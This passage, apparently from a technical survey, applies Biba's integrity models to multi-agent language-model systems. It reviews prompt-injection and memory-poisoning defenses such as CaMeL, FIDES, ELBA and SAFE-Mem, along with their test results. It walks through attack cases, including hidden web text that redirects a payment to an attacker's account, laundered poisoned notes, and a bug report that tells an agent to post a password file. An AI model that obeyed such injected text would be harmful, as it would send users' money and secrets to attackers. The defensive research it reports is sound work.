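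Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) tested a low-water-mark policy on language-model agents in *Language-Based Agent Control*. In their system, ELBA, the model acts by writing short Haskell programs. Each running program carries a label that records which sources have influenced it. If a program fetches a page from an outside site and then tries to write to a place that requires the user's level of trust, it stops with an error. A program can also have another agent read the page in isolation and return a sealed result, which leaves the first program's label unchanged.

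They used a set of workplace-chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. The benchmark's own injections failed against all four models tested, even without the policy. To simulate stronger attacks, they changed ELBA so that any agent that received an injection got the attacker's text as its only instruction.

| Model | Forced injections resisted without the policy | Resisted with it | Tasks completed without the policy | Completed with it |
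|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 523 of 735 | 351 of 735 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 557 of 735 | 312 of 735 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 558 of 735 | 338 of 735 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 of 735 | 735 of 735 | 494 of 735 | 294 of 735 |

The theorem predicts the perfect scores, so they are mainly evidence that the software enforces its policy correctly. The policy also blocked legitimate actions, so the agents completed between 33% and 44% fewer tasks with it on, a drop the theorem does not predict.

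Biba also describes a version of the low-water mark in which the levels of objects can fall too. Any subject may write to any object, and the object then takes the lower of its own level and the writer's. The web agent could write to the company's list of approved suppliers, and the list would drop to level 0. Biba thought this policy was poorly suited to a computer system because it makes damage visible without preventing it.

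Another variant records how far each subject and object might have been corrupted but enforces nothing. A purchasing team under that policy would pay the attacker, and an auditor could later find that level 0 material might have influenced the payment. Biba thought such a record could be useful where nobody is expected to attack.

### Ring

The ring policy takes its name from the protection rings in the Multics hardware. Under it, the planner reads the web agent's note and stays at level 3. It sees that $4,800 is under the user's limit of $6,000 and tells the payments agent to buy the chairs, which then arrive. This is the only one of the three policies that lets the team do what the user asked.

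It also lets the attack from the secrecy example succeed. If the planner acts on the hidden text on the attacker's page, it passes the account number to the payments agent, and the money goes to the attacker. The attack involves the same reads, writes and invocations as the honest purchase, so the policy cannot block one without blocking the other.

The proof about transfer paths fails at its first step under the ring policy, which drops the required condition il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Information can then go from a level 0 page to a level 3 payment order through a single planner.

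The ring policy still prevents direct sabotage. The web agent may not give the payments agent orders, and it may not add a name to the list of approved suppliers, although the secrecy rules would allow that addition. An attacker has to work through an agent that reads below its own level. In this team, that could be the planner, the payments agent, the records agent or the supplier agent, so the company has to rely on the judgment of four of its five agents.

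*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on a team of a supervisor, a researcher, a validator and an executor. In one attack, the team retrieves a document containing a forged approval. An agent with few privileges could pass the forgery on to an agent with more privileges, which then acts on it. The paper found that a separate authorization check could contain the damage even after an agent's own judgment had failed. A ring policy has no such check on a planner already at level 3.

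Biba acknowledged that a subject under the ring policy has to validate whatever it reads, and that someone has to verify that its program does so. He compared dropping "no read-down" to dropping "no write-down" from the secrecy policy, which would let Dick's text editor copy Tom's file. He still considered the ring policy a workable alternative where strict integrity was too cumbersome.

### What each policy assumes about an agent

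Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's report, explains that the three policies assume different things about a subject. For a level 3 planner, they come to this:

- Strict integrity assumes that the planner produces level 3 work if everything it reads is at level 3.
- The low-water mark assumes that the planner's work is as good as the least trusted thing it has read. From level 1 material it produces level 1 work, and it adds no faults of its own.
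- The ring policy assumes that the planner produces level 3 work from any material, because it handles bad input correctly.

All three policies therefore need some trust in the subject. Purdue University contrasts this with secrecy, because a program can introduce bad information without having read any but cannot leak a secret it has never read. If the user asks for 40 chairs and the planner orders 400, the planner has broken none of Biba's rules.

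The ring policy is the most demanding of the three, and prompt injection directly tests whether language models can meet its requirements. Narisetty and colleagues argue that no amount of training can guarantee that they will. They compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a poorly written program runs it. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, which works because SQL's grammar separates commands from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear.

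The test results they collect support the same conclusion. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In one test of Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, they succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

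Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 was somewhat weaker in OpenAI's own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, instructions hidden in material that agents process succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the version.

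These results make the ring policy more reasonable than it would have been a year earlier, at least for small, reversible purchases, but they do not make its assumption safe for large payments. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence. An attacker does not choose attacks at random and can plant many pages.

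The ring policy also depends on the planner resisting false claims as well as injected instructions. A planner that never obeys a stranger's command may still believe a fake shop's advertisement, and tests that count how often a model follows injected instructions do not measure how easily it is deceived.

### Faults that begin inside an agent

The threats discussed so far are what Biba calls external threats, in which one subsystem tries to change how another behaves, such as by supplying false data, calling it improperly or altering it directly. An internal threat comes from within a subsystem that is malicious or, as Biba thought more likely, incorrect.

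Access rules do little against internal threats, since a faulty program can do harm with the permissions it already has. Biba left these threats to program verification, which means checking before a program runs that it will behave as specified. The integrity policies assume this check has been done and are meant to keep other programs from invalidating that check.

That assumption does not carry over to agents. Engineers can verify a reference monitor, which is ordinary software and can be small. But no one knows how to fully specify good judgment about chairs, let alone prove that a language model meets the specification. Developers test models instead, which provides weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

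Biba faced a similar problem with hardware, which its makers had not designed to be proved correct. He suggested that exhaustive testing might be the only feasible way to check it. A language model can't be tested exhaustively, because its input can be almost any text.

Verification can still cover an agent's actions, though not how it decides on them. ELBA checks each program the model writes and runs only those that follow certain rules. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The check rejects any program that could write an invented entry, but it does not stop the agent from choosing the wrong paper.

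A team of agents may also be less varied than a team of programs. If all five purchasing agents run on one model, and that model has an unexplained preference for a certain brand of chair, the preference is present at level 3 from the start. Even strict integrity does not stop it, because no information has to move up from a lower level.

Biba's assumption that people who keep secrets are unlikely to commit sabotage does not help either. He based a program's integrity level partly on the trustworthiness of its user. All five agents in the purchasing team work for the same user, so the user's trustworthiness cannot distinguish between them. The planner can also make mistakes even if the user is honest.

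A company also cannot vet a model as it might vet an employee and then rely on the result in every role. A person's loyalty is fairly stable from one task to the next, whereas a model's reliability can depend heavily on where its input comes from. In the tests that TechRepublic describes, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that came directly from a user and 3.77% of those hidden in other material. The second rate is about 75 times the first, although the two are only roughly comparable because the sets of attacks were different. A model that passes the first kind of test might suit an agent that only talks to the user but be a poor choice for a planner that reads the web agent's notes.

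## How data, agents and memory get their levels

Integrity rules protect a team only if the labels are correct. The software has to assign the right label at the start and keep it attached while agents summarize a web page, save notes about it and return to those notes weeks later.

### Labels at the source

Text should get its label from the channel it arrived through, not from its content. Anyone can write "confirmed by the bank" on a web page, but sending that message over the bank's own authenticated connection is much harder. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026), software outside the model records one of four origins for everything an agent stores: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted external source.

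For the purchasing team, the first labels might look like this:

| Source | How the software recognizes it | First label |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A logged-in session | 3 |
| The operator's standing instructions | Part of the installed configuration | 3 |
| Company records | An authenticated connection to the company's database | 2 |
| A known supplier's document | The supplier's account or digital signature | 1 |
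| A web page, or anything unrecognized | None of the above | 0 |

Authenticating a tool shows which tool produced a result, but not where the data came from. A web search returns pages written by strangers, even if the operator wrote the search tool. Girrens and Wang handle this in SPA by giving each tool an output level. A result gets the lowest of that level and the levels of the tool's inputs. A web search with an output level of 0 returns level 0 text even if the user wrote the query. A currency converter with an output level of 3 returns a level 3 result for the user's figures, but a level 0 result for a price from the web.

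GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already uses integrity levels for agents that work on its projects. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels:

| Level | What gets it |
|---|---|
| Merged | Changes that have become part of the project's main code |
| Approved | Content from the project's owners, members and collaborators |
| Unapproved | Content from other contributors, including first-time ones |
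| None | Content from anonymous users and newcomers with no history |
| Blocked | Content from users whom the project has blocked |

Each workflow sets a minimum level, and the software removes anything below that level before the model sees it. This is close to Biba's "no read-down", with the minimum as the agent's level. GitHub Next suggests "merged" as the minimum for an agent that reviews code. An agent that sorts bug reports needs a lower minimum, because it has to read what outsiders write.

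### What sets an agent's level

An agent's output normally takes the lowest level in its context. SPA can be more precise because its model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, so software can identify which values each step will use. A step's level is min(d, a₁, …, aₙ), where a₁, …, aₙ are the levels of the values it uses and d is the lowest level of anything that determines whether it runs.

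Including d can lower an action's level even when every detail of the action is trusted. Suppose the plan is to order 40 chairs from a supplier the user named, at a price the user agreed, if the cheapest chair on the web costs more than $150. The supplier, quantity and price are all at level 3. But the condition depends on a web page, which is at level 0, so the order is at min(0, 3, 3, 3) = 0 and SPA rejects the plan. An attacker could have triggered or prevented the purchase by changing a price on the page, though they could not have redirected the money.

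The same reasoning applies to the agent itself. Its level can be no higher than that of anything that shapes its behavior:

il(agent) = min(il(model), il(code), il(tool descriptions), il(context))

The code is the easiest of these to vouch for, because it is ordinary software that the operator can review and protect from changes. Tool descriptions are riskier because the tool's supplier often writes them, and a model usually sees the name and description of every installed tool before it chooses one. A malicious description can therefore influence the plan before any tool runs.

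SPA has an optional mode that hides these descriptions. A model first works out from the user's request alone what tools the task would need, and the planner writes its plan for those imaginary tools. The software then tries to match the imaginary tools to real ones, which failed in about three quarters of Girrens and Wang's test runs. Even without label checks, hiding the descriptions cut the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53.0% to 14.1%.

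The model's own level is harder to justify. Developers train language models partly on public web pages, so applying the low-water mark literally would put every model, and every agent that runs on one, at level 0. An operator who wants an agent at level 3 has to vouch for the model on other grounds, such as tests. SPA's threat model excludes failures that begin inside the model, so SPA's labels do not measure the model's judgment.

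### Origin, alteration and truth

"Integrity" can mean that a message came from a trusted source, that it arrived unaltered, or that it is true. A message can have any of these properties without the others.

| Message | Trusted source? | Unaltered? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types a limit of $60,000 and means $6,000. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone changes the account number in a supplier's quotation on its way to the team. | Yes, originally | No | No |
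| A stranger posts an accurate review of a chair. | No | Yes | Yes |

Biba's levels concern the source. Hashes and signatures can detect alteration, and neither they nor the levels can establish truth.

*MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) addresses only the alteration of messages. Agents at different companies may communicate through an outside gateway that decrypts each message before passing it on, so whoever controls the gateway can rewrite the message. MIRROR sends each message over several routes. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes report the same hash. An attacker who controls two routes can change the message and compute a matching hash, but the other three routes will still report the original hash, so the receiver will reject the altered message.

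In tests with five routes, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, and every attack succeeded once the attacker controlled three, as the majority rule implies. It is harder to tell whether real routes fail independently, and the tests could not show this because all the routes shared one backend. Five routes through the same provider would give no protection against that provider.

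MIRROR needs no extra model calls, whereas having a language model judge each message used 35 times as many tokens in one test. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that digital signatures give stronger protection if the agents can manage the keys.

MIRROR does not protect against a compromised agent or a prompt injection. If the web agent copies the attacker's account number into its note, all five routes will deliver that number unchanged.

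### An authentic list of the wrong requirements

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signatures can protect a user's requirements as agents pass them on. An orchestrator reads a request and lists the mandatory requirements. Each item pairs an exact quotation from the request with a condition that software can check. Software signs the list, and other agents propose settings that a final agent combines into a decision. Software checks the decision against the list. If the decision fails, the final agent gets one chance to repair it, and the system refuses to act if the repair also fails.

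The table shows how often the team carried out a decision that broke one of the user's original requirements.

| Model | List altered in transit, unsigned | List altered in transit, signed | No attack, signed | Attack before signing, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 0% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% | 0% | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Signing the lists stopped every alteration in transit, but only by making the system refuse to act, which left the user's task undone. Even without an attacker, the signed lists still led to unsafe decisions because the orchestrator sometimes left out a requirement or wrote the wrong condition for it. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, its unsafe decisions fell to zero.

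In the attack before signing, the attacker added one line to the text that the orchestrator read as the request. The attacker used this line to withdraw a requirement, rewrite it or tell the orchestrator to omit it. Every unsafe decision came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. The rule that each item must quote the request did not help, because the attacker's line was part of the request.

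Chen and colleagues then designed checks to run before signing. One check blocks signing if a sentence in the request contains a word such as "must" and no item on the list covers that sentence. When they replayed the recorded runs, the checks prevented every unsafe decision after an injection. The checks also blocked 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b, though some of those requests would have ended in an unsafe decision without the checks.

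This is a best case for the checks, because the researchers drew some of their word lists from the attacks. The three models are small, and a stronger model might extract requirements more reliably. But a signature would still show only who signed the list, not whether it was correct.

### Poisoned notes

Memory lets an attack take effect later. Suppose the planner reads the attacker's page on Monday and saves a note in its own words: "Approved chair seller, pay into this account." When the user asks for more chairs on Friday, the planner finds the note, which now looks like a company decision.

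Louck calls this loss of origin laundering and describes two other ways it can happen. A trusted tool can repeat an attacker's text, or an attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that the copies seem to confirm one another. (When the text passes between agents instead, the result is boundary laundering.)

TMA-NM prevents laundering by fixing a note's authority when the agent writes it. A summary of an untrusted page is untrusted, however the agent words it, and so is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input. Before a payment or another consequential action, software checks whether the important value, such as the payee, came from untrusted memory. If it did, the action can proceed only if the user approves that exact action or two independent trusted sources confirm the value, which raises its trust level.

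Louck compared TMA-NM with other kinds of defense on eight models. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defense | Poisoned note stored directly | Laundered note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging whether the content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% |
| Tracing which earlier items a note came from | 0% | 47% |
| Labels that treat all stored memory as clean | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

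Tracing failed because the agent's paraphrase did not keep the link to the original page. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed and asked the user about the rest. When Louck removed the origin labels in a related test, attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense.

TMA-NM also worked with Mem0, a commercial memory system that rewrites what it stores. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of runs without the defense and in none of 96 runs with it. The labels survived the rewriting because TMA-NM keeps its own record of them outside Mem0.

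Louck also had software check every reachable state of a small model of the system, with three notes and up to two sessions, and none of the 3,270 states broke the rule. But the proof and the main tests assume that the software has the true origin of each item. They show that the rule works when the labels are correct, but not that a company will assign them correctly. TMA-NM also doesn't restrict ordinary answers, so a poisoned note can still change what an agent recommends.

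### Deciding what a memory may be used for

A poisoned page can still be a good source for some questions. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to remember that her team buys only services hosted in the EU. In the same message, she pastes a review of password managers and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the review falsely claims that her team has approved a product called LockNest. Three weeks later, the assistant should be able to tell her what the review said, but it should not use that claim as a reason to recommend LockNest.

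SAFE-Mem splits memory into separate claims and gives each claim three labels. The "kind" records what the claim would do if the assistant adopted it. From weakest to strongest, the kinds are description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. The "authority" is the strongest kind that the claim's source is entitled to establish, and the "scope" is the person it covers. A claim's effective level is the lower of its kind and its authority:

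λ(claim) = min(kind, authority)

The LockNest approval is labeled "permission", but it came from a web page, which has only enough authority for a description, so the approval's effective level is "description". When Alice asks what the review said, a description is enough, so the assistant can report the claim. When she asks which product to use, SAFE-Mem requires at least a preference that covers Alice, so it leaves the LockNest approval out of the model's context and supplies her rule about EU hosting.

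The researchers tested this on MPBench, a collection of attacks on agents' memory. "Recall" in the table is how often an assistant could later use something the user had explicitly asked it to remember.

| Model | Attack success: no defense | Attack success: TMA-NM | Attack success: SAFE-Mem | Recall: TMA-NM | Recall: SAFE-Mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
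| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

TMA-NM does much worse here than in Louck's tests, where it blocked nothing legitimate. One reason is that Louck counted permitted actions, while MPBench counts answers. Another is that this version of TMA-NM withheld every memory derived from outside content, and most requests to remember something came with such content. The comparison therefore mostly shows how much performance drops when whole memories are withheld.

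When harmless documents only suggested something about the user, SAFE-Mem avoided stating the suggestion as fact about half the time, compared with at least 94.7% for TMA-NM. SAFE-Mem also relies on a model to decide what kind of claim a question needs. In deciding whether a description was enough, GPT-5.6-terra matched human labels for 94.0% of requests and GPT-4o-mini for 85.3%. If the model misclassifies a request for advice as a question about what a page said, the poisoned claim can enter the context.

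The scope label matters when several people share a memory. In a test with medical records, an attacker planted notes that led an agent to look up the wrong patient. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it from running. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attacks, but removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have used, compared with 2.0% for SAFE-Mem.

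### Labels that last from one query to the next

SPA keeps stored text away from the planner. After each query, it saves every result in three parts: the value, its labels and a short description. The planner writes the description before it can see the result, so an attacker's text cannot get into the description. On Friday the planner might learn only that Monday's search produced "the price and seller of the cheapest chair". If its plan uses that result, the software retrieves the value with its original level 0 label, and the payments tool rejects it.

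Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting 97 AgentDojo tasks into conversations of two to five queries. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The planner could therefore usually find what it needed without seeing the stored text. But label checks cut task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly because legitimate plans also used outside data in sensitive actions.

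In the security tests, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time without the label checks and 0.2% with them. Even showing the stored values to the planner raised the rate only to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks rarely tried to exploit memory, so the case for SPA's labels rests more on its design than on this test.

### When the label is wrong

A user can give an attacker's text the highest level by pasting it into a request. SPA treats the user's whole query as trusted, so hidden text in a pasted page about chairs would start at level 3. The software can avoid this by recording pasted text as an attachment with its own label, as SAFE-Mem does with Alice's review, but it has to detect where the pasted text begins.

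A system that assigns levels also needs a way to handle users who want an agent to follow a document. In SAFE-Mem, a request such as "keep the settings in this document" can raise the authority of the document's claims, but no higher than the kind of authority the user asked for. If the user agrees to save bad advice, that advice still gains the authority.

When a label is missing, the software has to choose whether to trust the data by default. Louck tested both choices on a defense that traces where notes come from. When the defense trusted notes of unclear origin, 78% of attacks that used the agent's own summaries succeeded. When it treated them as untrusted, it stopped all of those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action that relied on such a note. Under both defaults, 74% of attacks that came through a trusted tool succeeded, because those notes had the wrong label. Labeling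 everything as it arrives avoids the choice for new notes, but a company that adds labels to an existing memory still has to choose a default for the old ones.

By default, GitHub gives public projects a minimum level of "approved" and private projects no minimum. It also rates everything in a private project as "approved". This is convenient when only employees write there, but if a company automatically copies customers' emails into a private project, the emails get the same rating as its engineers' comments.

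Documents of mixed origin are hard to label because a single level is wrong for part of the text. A supplier's brochure might quote customer reviews from the web. Labeling the whole brochure level 1 gives the reviews too much trust, but labeling it level 0 stops the supplier agent from using the supplier's own prices in its level 1 work. GitHub labels whole comments, so when a project member quotes a stranger's text, that text becomes "approved".

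Labeling smaller units of data helps. Girrens and Wang suggest labeling individual fields, so that an invoice's date and its account number could have different levels. SAFE-Mem labels individual claims, but it needs 18% to 20% more model calls than an undefended memory, and a model has to extract the claims. If that model's input includes any less trusted text when it extracts a claim, the claim gets the lowest authority of anything in the input.

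Sometimes a label is correct under the rules even though someone else now controls the source. If an attacker takes over a project member's GitHub account, everything the attacker posts from it is still labeled "approved". The project can block the account, which overrides every other setting, but only after somebody notices the takeover.

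## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Correct labels do not help much if one model both reads the web and decides what to buy. Under a strict integrity policy, that model cannot read the web, and under a low-water-mark policy, it can no longer buy anything once it has read the web. One way to avoid this is to split the agent into two models, one that chooses actions and sees only trusted text, and one that reads untrusted text and cannot act.

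Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed this division. A planning model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and keeps the results in numbered variables. Willison's example is an email summary, but the same steps work for the price of a chair:

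1. The planning model asks for a web search. The controller runs it, stores the page as $VAR1 and gives the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model asks for the price in $VAR1. The controller sends the page to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
3. The planning model tells the controller to show the user "The cheapest chair costs $VAR2", and the controller fills in the price.

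The planning model works at level 3 and never reads data from lower levels. It can still pass along a price from the web without reading it, so the agent can report that price.

The planning model cannot compare the price with the user's limit, though, because it never receives the price. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, such as "under $150" and "not under $150". The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planning model. An attacker's page might still cause the wrong answer, but the answer cannot carry new instructions.

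Willison called the proposal "pretty bad". The design makes an assistant more complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. Willison expected people to learn to click "OK" without reading if they had to approve every action, which was the obvious alternative.

The proposal also had a flaw that Willison had not noticed. Suppose the user wants the agent to pay the seller. The quarantined model extracts an account number from the page, and the attacker's hidden text causes it to return the attacker's account. The planning model then makes the payment as planned, but the variable holds the attacker's account, so the money goes there.

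### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is meant to fix this flaw. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The planning model sees only trusted text and turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the chairs, the program might have three steps:

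1. Search the web for the chair and store the result as "page".
2. Have the quarantined model extract "price" and "account" from "page".
3. If 40 times "price" is under $6,000, pay that amount to "account".

The planning model writes all three steps before the search runs. Software called an interpreter then carries them out. The interpreter can compare the price with the limit even though the planning model never receives the price, which removes one of the restrictions in Willison's design.

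The interpreter also tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tag. One records the sources a value came from and is in effect an integrity label. The other lists the people who may read the value and is in effect a secrecy label. A value computed from other values keeps a record of their sources, so the tag on "account" shows that it came from the web.

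Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for payments could accept a price from the web, since the program caps the total at $6,000, but require the account number to come from the company's own records. The attacker's account number would fail this check, and the software could stop or ask the user.

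Somebody has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's answer of "No" to the question of whether CaMeL solves prompt injection. The paper's reasons include the work of maintaining policies and the risk of tiring users with approval requests.

Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL paper's main result on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.7 to 2.9 times as many tokens.

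Later tests found a much larger loss. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. On AgentDojo's Slack suite of workplace-chat tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed only 4 to 6 of 21 tasks with policies on, depending on the model. One likely reason is that banking and Slack contain most of the AgentDojo tasks in which outside data has to decide what the agent does. The 77% is therefore a poor guide to an agent whose main job is to act on what it reads.

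CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so a plan can run for a long time before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only after the agent has analyzed the whole incident. The researchers' own system, CaMeLoT, turns the program into a diagram of states and checks every path through it before running any tool. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends it to the planning model, which can repair the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

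### FIDES

CaMeL's planning model writes its whole program before it sees any results. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one action at a time. When a tool returns a result, the software compares each part's label with the current level of the model's context. If reading a part would lower that level, the software stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model sees the other parts directly.

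The model can then pass the variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it lowers the context's integrity level to that of the contents. FIDES therefore starts with strict integrity and lets the model switch to the low-water mark when it has no other way to continue.

The software checks a policy before each tool call, and the policy can treat parts of the call differently. For a call that sends a message, for example, it can require that only trusted text led to the call and the choice of recipient, but allow untrusted text in the body. An agent can then send a colleague a summary of a web page without the page's text affecting who receives it.

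FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. Its labels record each value's type as well as its level, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text can carry any instruction. A policy may let a sensitive action use the yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it.

They compared FIDES with an ordinary agent and with a stricter version that hides all untrusted text and can never open it or ask about it. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The counts of successful attacks exclude cases that AgentDojo wrongly counted as successes, such as a payment that the software had blocked. The task figures are averages over AgentDojo's four environments in runs without attacks.

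| Agent | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Hides all untrusted text | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With the checks on, no attack succeeded even against the ordinary agent, so the benefit of hiding text is that the agent can complete more tasks. An ordinary agent's context drops to "untrusted" as soon as it reads a web page, and the checks then block most of what it tries. FIDES keeps the context trusted for longer. It completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model that was better at using the variables.

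The travel tasks were an exception. Most of their tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the text only made the work harder. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 41% of these tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 73%.

A model that cannot see some of the data may also decide on too little evidence. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change the password if there is a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates but hid the descriptions, which outsiders can write. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and no policy forbade it, but the description might have shown that the payment was harmless.

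Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature for Python. The documentation describes an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker's report contains hidden text that tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post it as a public comment. Reading the report makes the agent's context untrusted, and reading the file makes it private. The tool for writing files isn't allowed to run in an untrusted context, and the tool for posting comments isn't allowed to run in a private one. A developer can have the software block such calls, ask the user about them, or only record labels while testing how well they work.

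Narisetty and colleagues warn that in the released version a forgotten label counts as trusted. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, the framework treats output from an unlabeled tool as untrusted, which is the safe choice for integrity. But it also treats that output as public, so private files returned by an unlabeled tool would get past the secrecy check. Microsoft also lists a limitation that leads to label creep. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the text.

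### A sub-agent that may act until it reads

The quarantined model has no tools in either CaMeL or FIDES. This is safe but awkward for an agent like the web agent, which may need to follow a link to find a price. Language-Based Agent Control, the approach behind Zhou and colleagues' ELBA system, lets a sub-agent keep its tools but restricts their use once it has read something untrusted.

The sub-agent starts with the same permissions as its parent. Reading a web page lowers its label, after which it can still run another search but can no longer make a payment. The parent keeps its own level and receives a sealed result. It can pass that result to a tool that accepts data at the lower level, or open it and drop to that level itself.

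This is Biba's low-water mark, applied to a short-lived sub-agent instead of the planner. Only the sub-agent's level drops, so the planner no longer needs a restart to recover its own. A parent can give a sub-agent fewer permissions than it has itself, but never more. ELBA enforces this limit by checking each program with Haskell's type system, in which a program's type records what effects it may have.

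Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks, without attacks:

| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

With policies on, ELBA completed up to twice as many tasks as CaMeL, but always fewer than half of them. The sample was only 21 tasks, but the gap was similar under attack. With one type of injection, ELBA completed between 43 and 52 of 105 runs and CaMeL between 23 and 30. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that ELBA can write new code after it has seen some data. ELBA took about three times as long, because each new piece of code needs another call to the model.

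### Control-flow integrity and noninterference

These systems do not all guarantee the same thing. CaMeL's separation of the two models gives it control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping an agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches the agent takes but may not add new ones. This guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed multi-CaMeL to close this gap.

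The earlier plan was to order from a named supplier if the cheapest chair on the web costs more than $150. Under that plan, a web page can determine whether the order goes ahead but cannot add a second payment.

How much this protects the user depends on the plan. Garby and colleagues found an extreme case when they ran CaMeL with its policies off. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any tool in any order. Every call was in the plan, so the agent still had control-flow integrity, but attacks succeeded in two of the runs.

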